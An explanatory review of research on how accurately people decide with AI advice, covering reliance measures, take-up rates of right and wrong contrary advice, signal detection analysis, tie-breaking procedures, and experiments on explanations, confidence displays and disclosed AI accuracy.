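# How accurately people decide as AI advice improves, and how attentively they review automated flags

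## How accuracy and reliance are measured when a person decides with AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. For example, a dermatologist sees a model's assessment of a skin lesion before deciding on a biopsy, or a judge sees a risk score before setting bail. In review work, the advice is often a flag, an automated mark on an item that may have a problem, which the reviewer accepts or rejects. Organisations keep a person in charge even where the AI is more accurate, partly because a person, unlike a program, can be held legally responsible for a decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Keeping a person in charge might also improve accuracy, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. A person who catches the machine's errors might do better than either would alone,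 an outcome researchers call complementarity.

Three percentages describe how a person performs with AI advice. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases the person decides correctly without advice. Advice accuracy is the share on which the AI's recommendation is correct. Assisted accuracy is the share the person decides correctly after seeing the recommendation. The person can err by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). When developers improve the advice, the effect on assisted accuracy depends on how these two errors change.

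### One hundred cases

Take 100 yes-or-no cases, a person who gets 70 of them right unaided, and an AI that gets 80 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is right on 80% of the cases the person gets right and on 80% of the cases the person gets wrong. The cases then divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
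| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The person and the AI agree on 62 cases, including 6 where both are wrong. With only two possible answers, they must give the same wrong one in those 6, so the advice confirms the mistake. They disagree on the other 38, and advice affects accuracy almost entirely through these cases. The person would get 70 cases right by ignoring the advice, 80 by always following it, and 94 by picking the correct side of every disagreement.

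Real people land somewhere inside that range, and a short formula gives the place. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, write assisted accuracy as

$$p_H p_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_A H$$

where $p_H$ is unaided accuracy and $p_A$ is advice accuracy. $H$ and $F$ are take-up rates: the share of right contrary advice that the person accepts, and the share of wrong contrary advice that the person accepts. The first term covers the 56 cases where both are right. The second covers the 14 where only the person is right, and the person keeps a correct answer there only by rejecting the advice. The third covers the 24 where only the AI is right, and the person gains one of these only by accepting it. So the person in the example gets $56 + 14(1-F) + 24H$ cases right. With the average rates that Berger and colleagues measured, 34% for right contrary advice and 20%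 for wrong, that comes to about 75, which is better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone.

A person beats the AI in this example only if $24H - 14F$ exceeds 10. Even someone who never accepted wrong advice would need to accept at least 42% of the right contrary advice. Beating one's own unaided score is much easier, because right contrary advice outnumbers wrong by 24 to 14. A person who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each piece of contrary advice would rise from 70 to 75 on average.

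The formula assumes that people never abandon an answer the AI shares, which is probably close enough to true. It also assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent, which is more doubtful because some cases are hard for everybody. The ceiling would fall from 94 to 80 if the AI were right on every case the person got right, since the person would have nothing to correct, and it would rise to 100 if the two never erred on the same case. Because the same two accuracies allow different amounts of complementarity, a researcher who has the person's own answers should count the four cells directly instead of multiplying.

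### How much people rely, and how well

The obvious measure of reliance, how often the final answer matches the AI's, is a poor guide to whether the reliance was good. A person who never looked at the advice would still match it in 62 of the 100 cases. Two reviewers who each match it in 80 cases can also differ widely in accuracy. Suppose one accepts 18 of the 24 pieces of correct contrary advice and none of the 14 incorrect pieces, and gets 88 cases right. The other accepts 4 of the correct pieces and all 14 incorrect ones, and gets 60 right.

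In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculate how widely final accuracy can vary for a given AI accuracy and rate of agreement. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a person agrees with it 70% of the time, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. If the person cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, the expected accuracy is 58%. Over ten decisions, such a person still has about an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI by luck, which an experimenter could mistake for complementarity.

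When people agree with an AI more often, they usually follow more of both its correct and its incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases that participants handled correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Agreement with the AI also rose, but the rise did not differ detectably between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and the paper warns against reading the gain in accuracy as better detection of errors. A general increase in agreement improves accuracy as long as the advice that contradicts people's own judgment is right more often than wrong, so it would reduce accuracy with an AI bad enough to fail that condition.

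For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over the cases where person and AI disagree, and then split the lost accuracy in two. They ask how well an ideal reasoner would do with the same information, and how well that reasoner would do if forced to accept contrary advice exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between those two scores is the loss from relying too much or too little overall. Whatever loss remains comes from accepting the advice on the wrong cases, which is a failure of discrimination. The reviewer above who scored 60 accepted contrary advice 18 times. Eighteen well-chosen acceptances would have given 88, so 28 of the 34 points between that reviewer and the ceiling of 94 are discrimination loss. (The 94 assumes somebody who always knows which side is right. Guo and colleagues'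 ideal reasoner only makes the best use of what is on the screen, and may score lower.)

The split can change how an experiment is interpreted. Guo and colleagues re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, but correcting the overall rate would have gained them very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The estimated size of that loss depends on a benchmark fitted to the same data, which overstates how well an ideal reasoner would do, but a coarser version of the benchmark led to the same conclusions.

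Berger and colleagues make a similar separation with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. Let $H$ be the share of right contrary advice a person accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong contrary advice. Discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $z$ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. General reluctance to accept advice is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$. Somebody who accepts 84% of right and 50% of wrong contrary advice has a $d'$ of about 1, and so does somebody who accepts 50% and 16%. But in the 100 cases the first gets about 83 right and the second about 80, because accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person.

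### Asking for the person's own answer first

To measure how often people adopt AI advice that differs from their own view, researchers need to know what they thought before seeing it. The standard solution is the judge-advisor procedure, in which the participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used some version of this procedure. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so researchers can sort cases into eight combinations. Without the first answer, they cannot tell whether a person whose correct final answer matches the AI's already knew it or got it from the advice.

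Where there is no first answer, researchers can estimate take-up by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group that worked unaided. Suppose 40% of the unaided group contradict the AI's correct answer on a case, but only 30% of those who saw the advice do. A quarter of the possible change has happened, so $H$ for that case is 25%. Berger and colleagues use this method for the data sets that lack first answers. It is rougher, partly because it cannot show who changed their mind. Also, when nobody in the unaided group disagreed with the AI, Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero, as though everyone had refused to switch, when in fact no one could have switched.

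Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's judgements together with the image, and eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing them. Final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. Most findings were absent from most images, which makes agreement easy and the gap look small. When the AI had flagged a finding, radiologists marked it present 71% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. The second group revised only 5% of the provisional answers on which the AI disagreed with them. They seem to have resisted both good and bad advice. On the findings with the most dependable ground truth, they did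 slightly worse than the first group when the AI was right and slightly better when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same, 90% against 91%, though groups of eight and eleven were too small to reliably show a small difference.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found close to the opposite. In the experiment, 130 people tried two well-known puzzles that invite a wrong first guess, with help available through prepared ChatGPT prompts. People without help got 33% right, people with help from the start got 49%, and people invited to answer first, who could skip that step, got 67%. The last group also opened about twice as many prompts. But the help was always correct, so any extra use of it counted as improvement, and the experiment cannot show whether answering first made anyone better at spotting bad advice. One likely reason for the different result is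 that these participants had to seek out the advice, and a failed attempt may have led them to do so, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's judgements whether they wanted them or not.

Other results are mixed. Schoeffer and colleagues re-examined a 2022 image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that answering before seeing the advice lowered both agreement with the AI and final accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on predicting re-arrest in which the order made no clear difference. It is therefore safest to apply take-up rates from answer-first experiments only to people who have just committed to an answer. Many people at work see the case and the advice together, and their take-up rates could be higher.

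### Shortfall, plateau and reversal

Plotting assisted accuracy against advice accuracy gives a response curve. The shortfall is how far assisted accuracy falls below advice accuracy. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where the advice gets better but the person's decisions improve little or not at all. A reversal is a stretch where better advice makes the decisions worse.

The formula shows why these need separate names. If $p_H$, $H$ and $F$ stay fixed while the advice improves, the response curve is a straight line with slope $p_H F + (1-p_H)H$. For a person who is right 70% of the time unaided and accepts 50% of right and 20% of wrong contrary advice, the slope is 0.29. Raising advice accuracy from 80% to 90% then raises assisted accuracy from about 79% to about 82%, and the shortfall grows from 1 point to 8 even though the person's behavior hasn't changed. A growing shortfall is therefore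 not evidence that people have become lazier or more stubborn.

A slope made from those rates cannot be negative, and it is zero only for somebody who accepts no contrary advice. In this model, a true plateau or reversal therefore means that something besides the AI's accuracy has changed. If the person's acceptance of right contrary advice fell from 50% to 39% as the AI improved, the whole gain would disappear. If the person put less work into the cases and their unaided accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, assisted accuracy would fall to about 77%, a reversal. A better AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which raises $F$ even if the person works just as hard.

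The three patterns also require different amounts of evidence. One level of advice accuracy is enough to show a shortfall, as long as the researcher scores the person and the AI on the same cases. Showing that the advice helped at all also requires a comparison with unaided decisions. Showing a reversal requires at least two levels of advice accuracy, with comparable people and cases at each, and a drop too large to be due to chance.

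A plateau is harder to identify. Suppose people score 75% both with advice that is 60% accurate and with advice that is 90% accurate. The curve may be flat between those points, or it may climb to 80% somewhere in between and fall back. If people score slightly higher with the better advice, the curve may be a shallow straight line, or it may rise early and then flatten. Testing only two levels of advice accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities or locate the point where a curve flattens. That takes several levels, with some close together around the suspected bend. It also takes many decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point gain in the example above at the 5% significance threshold, an experimenter would need about 3,000 independent decisions at each level, and more in practice because one person's decisions resemble each other. An experiment with a few hundred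 decisions per level would often find no significant difference even when the curve was still rising.

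## Ten data sets: how often people accept advice that contradicts them

The slope of the response curve depends on how often people accept right and wrong advice that contradicts them. The broadest estimate of those two rates comes from Berger and colleagues, who re-analysed ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Every task required a choice between two answers, and every data set allows a comparison of decisions made with and without AI advice.

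| Task | Decision-makers | AI right | Person and AI disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, first study | 109 dermatologists | 80% | 33% |
| Skin cancer, second study | 20 dermatologists | 83% | 35% |
| Bowel lesions in colonoscopy videos | 10 experienced endoscopists | 79% | 20% |
| The same videos | 11 less experienced endoscopists | 79% | 25% |
| Deepfake videos | 304 online participants | 78% | 42% |
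| True and false news headlines | 241 US survey participants | 52% | 48% |
| Genuine and fake hotel reviews | 80 online workers | 87% | 49% |
| Positive and negative beer reviews | 92 online workers | 84% | 30% |
| Positive and negative book reviews | 91 online workers | 84% | 22% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 271 online workers | 67% | 38% |

The last column is the share of cases in which an unaided person's answer differs from the AI's.

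On average across the ten sets, the AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases it was right and contradicted the person, and people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In 13% it was wrong and contradicted the person, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 decisions, people therefore got about 14 wrong by refusing good corrections and fewer than 3 wrong by accepting bad ones, so under-reliance caused roughly five times as many errors as over-reliance. In another 10 cases, the person and the AI were both wrong.

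These rates probably overstate the influence of the advice. In the colonoscopy study, endoscopists diagnosed the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart, and saw the AI's diagnosis only the second time. Some of them would have changed their minds in those weeks without any advice, and a change in the AI's direction counts as acceptance. The accuracy figures that Berger and colleagues report also suggest a weaker effect. Advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points on cases where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, which makes a net gain of roughly 3 points. The take-up rates imply a gain of 4.5. (Some of that gap may come from differences in how the averages weight the data sets.)

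Another problem with the headline data is that the adviser, ChatGPT 3.5, was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the analysis counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. A reader who ignored an "unsure" answer and believed a true headline therefore appears to have resisted bad advice, even though "unsure" is hardly advice at all.

All ten data sets date from 2019 to 2024, and some of the AI systems were simple even then. The one that judged hotel reviews was a standard statistical classifier that used word counts. People who now use far more capable systems every day may accept advice that contradicts them more often, so the 34% is best treated as a historical figure.

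### A calculated response curve

For a person who is right 70% of the time unaided, those two take-up rates turn the accuracy formula into a straight line. Assisted accuracy is 56% plus 0.242 times advice accuracy:

| Advice accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted accuracy | 70.5% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 80.2% |

Each ten-point increase in the advice's accuracy adds 2.4 points to the person's accuracy. Advice that is less than about 58% accurate takes the person below their unaided 70%. When the advice is between about 58% and 74% accurate, the person does better than they would alone and better than the AI. Above about 74%, the AI is more accurate than the person, and the gap widens as the advice improves. Even perfect advice raises the person's accuracy only to 80%, because it contradicts them on the 30 cases in 100 that they would have got wrong,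 and they accept only about 10 of those corrections.

The curve is an illustration. Each data set has one AI at one level of accuracy, and the calculation assumes that the rates at which people accept advice do not change as the AI improves. People who noticed the improvement might accept more of its advice, which would make the curve steeper. Experiments that set the accuracy of the advice can test this. If people accepted contrary advice twice as often when it was right (68% of the time) and nothing else changed, they would be 87% accurate with a 90% accurate AI, still below the AI's own accuracy.

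The line never becomes flat, but an experimenter could easily conclude that it does, because detecting the difference between 75.4% and 77.8% would take nearly 5,000 independent decisions at each level of advice.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Berger and colleagues explain these losses with signal detection theory. In their model, each piece of contrary advice gives the person an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice looks more convincing on average, but some wrong advice looks more convincing than some right advice. The person sets a threshold and accepts any contrary advice that looks more convincing than that.

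Discrimination ($d'$) is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, and reluctance ($c$) is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. With a lower threshold, a person accepts more advice, both right and wrong. They can accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice only if $d'$ increases.

Acceptance rates of 34% and 20% correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they were also reluctant to accept either. The model can show which of the two weaknesses costs more. For a person who is right 70% of the time unaided, it gives these accuracies:

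| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average take-up rates | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| Same discrimination, best possible threshold | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| Twice the discrimination, same reluctance | 75.8% | 80.4% |

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, contrary advice is right as often as it is wrong. Lowering the threshold for accepting it then gains little, because the person accepts nearly as much extra wrong advice as extra right advice. Only getting better at telling right advice from wrong helps much.

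When the 90% accurate AI contradicts the person, it is right 27 times for every 7 times it is wrong. The person can't tell right advice from wrong well enough to gain by rejecting much of it, so they do best by accepting almost everything. If they stayed as reluctant as before, they would need a $d'$ of about 2.6, six times the average, to match the AI. Reluctance is therefore the main reason people fall short of an AI that is much better than they are. But accepting everything only brings the person level with the AI, because they no longer correct any of its errors. To do better than the AI, they have to recognise at least some of its mistakes.

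The hotel and book reviews come close to these two situations. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, hardly better than guessing. If their errors were independent, advice that contradicted people would be right more than six times as often as it was wrong, and Berger and colleagues conclude that people should simply have accepted more of it. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People had little bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, and becoming generally more or less willing to accept it would not have helped. They needed to get much better at recognising which advice was right.

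People did not seem to adjust their reliance to their own ability either. Less accurate people have more to gain from accepting advice, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in discrimination or reluctance between people with the lowest and highest unaided accuracy.

In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether advice or an alternative procedure would be more accurate. This test is weaker than it sounds because the predictions use accuracies and take-up rates from the same data. The result still suggests that the model leaves out little that matters for those comparisons.

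### A second person to break ties

In the alternative procedure, which Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides the case, also without advice, so no one has to judge advice.

In the example of 100 cases, the person is right on 70 and the AI on 80. They agree on 62 cases and are right on 56 of those. If a second person with 70% accuracy decided the other 38 independently, they would get about 27 right, for a total of 83, more than either the person or the AI alone.

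Real tie-breakers were less successful. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people changed their own answer on its advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too, so the second person tends to repeat the AI's mistake. At those rates, the total in the example falls to just under 80 correct decisions, which is still about 4 more than the same person would make with advice.

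Berger and colleagues measured a similar gain. Pooled over the ten data sets, tie-breaking was 4.45 points more accurate than advice. It was more accurate in all ten, though by only 0.3 points on beer reviews. On headlines, the estimated gain was 3 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 10 points better.

Tie-breaking was more accurate than advice on average, but this combines a gain of about 10 points when the AI was right with a loss of about 12 points when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the average advantage would disappear with an AI that was right only about 53% of the time. Tie-breaking could also be a bad choice with a much better AI if the AI's few errors were especially harmful, since people catch fewer of them with this method.

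It also needs more human work. The paper's main text reports that 22% to 49% of cases went to a tie-breaker, while its table of costs gives 20% for the experienced endoscopists. Some of the gain therefore comes from having a second person look at the harder cases. An organisation could instead spend those hours on, for example, a second person who also sees the advice.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had given on their own, so nobody in the data worked as a first reader or a tie-breaker. In practice, a first reader might take less care knowing that a colleague would settle any disagreement. A tie-breaker would know that every case was contested, which might make them more careful or just slower.

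The accuracy of tie-breaking depends heavily on who breaks the tie. In the studies that recorded the same people with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by unaided accuracy. When someone from the bottom third answered first and someone from the top third settled disagreements with the AI, tie-breaking was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person advice. When both people came from the bottom third, it was about a point less accurate than advice. When someone from the top third answered first and someone from the bottom third broke the ties, it was about 3 points less accurate. An organisation with only a few very good reviewers would do best to reserve them for disagreements.

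### Whether explanations improve discrimination

Developers often try to improve discrimination by explaining the advice, hoping people will notice when the AI's reasons are bad. Four of the ten data sets include a total of 16 conditions with explanations, covering another 50,000 decisions. Some highlighted the words in a review that most influenced the AI or showed examples alongside the review. In one of the skin cancer studies, dermatologists saw which features of a lesion supported the AI's diagnosis. Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in discrimination or reluctance, and the dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

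Tie-breaking was more accurate than 11 of the 16 conditions, about equal to two, and less accurate than three. But in three of the 11, people saw an explanation without the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. Excluding those three, tie-breaking was more accurate than 8 of 13 conditions.

Tie-breaking's three losses were all on hotel reviews, where the tie-breakers were barely better than chance. The biggest loss, 6 points, came when people were told how accurate the AI was but were given no explanations of its individual answers. When people saw only the AI's predictions, tie-breaking won by nearly 7 points. Telling people the AI's accuracy therefore seems to have improved their results by about 13 points, which makes sense if reluctance to accept the AI's advice was a large part of the problem.

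A later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether showing people more about the advice helps them catch its errors. Its 240 participants used photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1 to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the overall verdict. A second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, a third saw the overall verdict and a written explanation, and a fourth saw all of these.

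Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the barest display to 66.9% with the fullest. People followed right advice more often (77.4% of cases, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). In signal detection terms, counting all advice and not only contrary advice, $d'$ rose from about 0.31 to 0.38, while the threshold for following the AI fell by about 0.25. The richer display mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI. Even with the fullest display, they were 8 points less accurate than if they had followed every verdict.

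Showing people the two separate verdicts changed their decisions when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. On listings where they agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80%, and cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. People treated the agreement as confirmation, but it was worthless as evidence because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

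In systems where such a conflict does predict errors, people might learn to use it as a warning, especially if they found out afterwards whether the AI had been right. The participants did not find out. The study also used only 16 listings on which the AI was wrong, so it could have missed a small improvement in catching errors, although the measured change was a decline.

Earlier research on a much wider range of tasks also found little benefit from explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either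 comparison.

Evidence on explanations has since become more mixed. In an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone.

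Those gains could come from people accepting more advice, as in the used-car experiment, rather than from detecting errors better. The result is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The authors checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so coding errors could also have affected the result.

In the 2024 analysis, the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered more than explanations. Together they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better. This is partly to be expected when people make the final decision and mostly keep their own answers. Suppose the AI is right 73% of the time and people accept advice that contradicts them at the average rates from the ten data sets. A person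 who is right 55% of the time alone would then reach only 63%, while a person who is right 81% of the time would stay at about 81%.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) with those same starting accuracies. The AI's help raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% on bird photographs. If the errors were independent, reaching 90% would require people to accept at least 65% of the right contrary advice, even if they accepted none of the wrong advice. They must have been fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI on it. If so, people will find it hardest to recognise an AI's mistakes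 on the tasks where it outperforms them most.

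## Experiments that set the accuracy of the advice

The curve calculated from the ten data sets is based on the assumption that people accept contrary advice equally often whatever its quality. Researchers can test this by giving different groups AIs of different accuracy and comparing how accurately each group decides.

### Classifiers worse than, level with and better than people

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, asked 132 online workers to identify objects in distorted photographs. Each of the 256 images showed one of 16 everyday things, such as a bear, a clock or a truck, under one of eight levels of visual noise. Every worker had help from one of three image classifiers, which the researchers had trained to be less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The AI's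 answer appeared beside 192 of the images but not the other 64. Workers saw the right answer after each image.

People did better with any of the three classifiers than they did alone, and the improvement grew with the classifier's accuracy. The group published overall figures for two smaller versions of the task in the same year. In one, 60 people saw the advice together with the image. In the other, 75 people answered first and could then revise their answers.

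| Classifier | AI compared with unaided people | Assisted accuracy, advice shown with image | Assisted accuracy, own answer first | Assisted people compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | less accurate | 57% | 56% | more accurate |
| B | about equal | 62% | 61% | about equal |
| C | more accurate | 68% | 65% | about equal |

The researchers compared the AI with unaided people separately at each noise level, so the table shows only which was more accurate. The response curve rises at every step. It starts above the accuracy of the advice and meets it once the AI is about as accurate as unaided people. With classifier A, people who received advice did better than either unaided people or the AI alone, which is complementarity. With classifier C, they roughly matched the AI, which was better than unaided people, so there was little or no shortfall.

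The two versions gave similar results, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference at any level. With 20 to 25 people per classifier, they could easily have missed a small difference, but Schoeffer and colleagues' later re-analysis found that answering first reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Estimating when people accept advice

The group also wanted to know when people took the AI's answer in place of their own. For those who saw the advice together with the image, the researchers built a statistical model to estimate what each person would have answered alone. From the images that people classified without help, the model estimates each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the chance $\theta$ that a given person would have identified a given image alone. If the AI is right and the person switches to a contrary answer with probability $\alpha$, the person's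 chance of being right becomes

$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Someone who would get half of a set of images right alone, and gets 80% right with correct advice, has an $\alpha$ of 0.6. The model estimates $\alpha$ separately for each of the 36 combinations of the person's confidence (three levels), the AI's displayed confidence (four levels) and the classifier (three).

People switched most often when they were unsure and the AI was confident. They also switched more often with the more accurate classifiers. Nobody had told them how accurate their classifier was, so they must have learned it from the feedback. The people who gave a first answer, whose switching the researchers could observe directly, showed the same pattern. Because take-up in this task rose as the advice improved, rather than staying fixed, the response curve is steeper than the calculated one.

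To judge how good these habits were, the researchers generated random policies, each a different set of switching probabilities, and calculated how accurate people would have been under each. The average person's policy beat 97% of the random ones with classifier A, 87% with B and 92% with C. This is a fairly easy test, since under a random policy a confident person may well follow an unsure AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also used a much stricter comparison, which counted an image as solved if either the person or the AI would have identified it, and people came close to that maximum too.

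With classifier C, though, people came close to the ceiling while doing only about as well as the AI, so the ceiling was probably not far above the AI's accuracy. People can't have known many answers that the AI missed, and they would have done almost as well by accepting nearly all its advice. The result with C is therefore weak evidence that people could catch the errors of an AI more accurate than they were. The result with A is stronger evidence of good judgment, because A was less accurate than people and accepting all its advice would have lowered their accuracy.

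These results look much better than those from the ten data sets in which Berger and colleagues found that people accepted only 34% of correct advice that contradicted their own judgement. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons why their participants did well: most people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, stating their confidence made them deliberate, and the feedback taught them what the AI was good at. They varied none of these factors, so the explanations are untested. Participants may also have done well because suggestions are unusually easy to check in this task. If the AI suggests "bicycle" for a noisy image, a person who could not identify it can look for wheels, but there is no similar way to check a claim that a hotel review is fake.

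### Showing how confident the AI is

The display may also have helped. It shaded each of the 16 categories according to the probability the classifier gave it, so one category was dark green when the classifier was confident and several were lighter green when it was unsure. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, gave each of 135 people advice from one of three classifiers, and showed about half of them only the AI's top answer, without the shading. Each person answered, saw the advice, answered again and then learned the right answer.

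| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Well below people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About level with people | no significant difference | 41% higher |
| Above people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

For somebody who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, those changes in the odds mean being right about 54% of the time with the worst classifier and about 63% with the best. Showing confidence therefore made the response curve steeper. Opposing effects like these could cancel out in an average over many AIs, which may be part of why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from confidence displays in their 2024 analysis.

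With the best classifier, people switched less often and were right more often. They seem to have used the shading to reject some of the bad advice, especially when they were confident themselves. The worst classifier's stated confidence was also the least reliable guide to whether it was right, so the shading may have misled people. But the classifiers differed in both accuracy and the reliability of their confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

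*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) assigned 110 people to five AIs. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. People started at 53% to 57% accuracy and finished at 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% with the four AIs. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, yet the people who used it also reached 78%.

To reach that accuracy, participants must have known whether to trust themselves or the AI in nearly every disagreement, so the fifth AI's confidence must have been very informative. Participants were right 57% of the time alone, and if their errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them was right in only 81% of cases. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact figures are rough, but the differences are large. Comparing only the 55% AI with the least informative 66% AI would show people's accuracy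 falling by 11 points as the AI's accuracy rose, even though the AI's higher accuracy did no harm.

Overstating an AI's confidence can also improve people's decisions. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou with four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. The researchers inflated the AI's stated confidence, for example from 70% to 80%, whether it was right or wrong. People's accuracy rose by about 2 to 6 points. Without the inflation, they largely ignored advice given with 60% to 70% confidence, although the AI was better at these tasks than they were.

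The exaggeration made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, so it would probably do harm if the AI were less accurate than its users. Users who got feedback might also learn to discount the exaggeration.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

People who can't learn how accurate an AI is from feedback could be told. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this on 545 people, using transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. Three contestants on the show claim to be the same person, and two of them are lying. Participants read five transcripts, picked the contestant they thought was honest in each, and then saw an AI's pick. They could keep their own answer or submit the AI's.

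The AI's picks came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose transcripts so that each participant's adviser was right on one, two or three out of five. Half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding, while the others knew only that an AI had made the picks.

| Adviser's accuracy | Disclosed? | Unaided accuracy | Decisions switched to the AI's pick | Assisted accuracy |
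|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 40% | no | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 60% | no | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 20% | yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

The switching column gives percentages of all decisions, including those where the person already agreed with the AI. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, they disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time, and those who did not know its quality accepted its advice in a little over a third of those cases. The rate was about the same for all three advisers, as one would expect from people with no feedback or other information about them.

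When people weren't told how accurate the adviser was, advice that was right 20% of the time lowered their scores by 4.6 points compared with their own first answers. Advice that was right 40% of the time lowered scores by about 2 points, which could be chance, and advice that was right 60% of the time raised them by 10.

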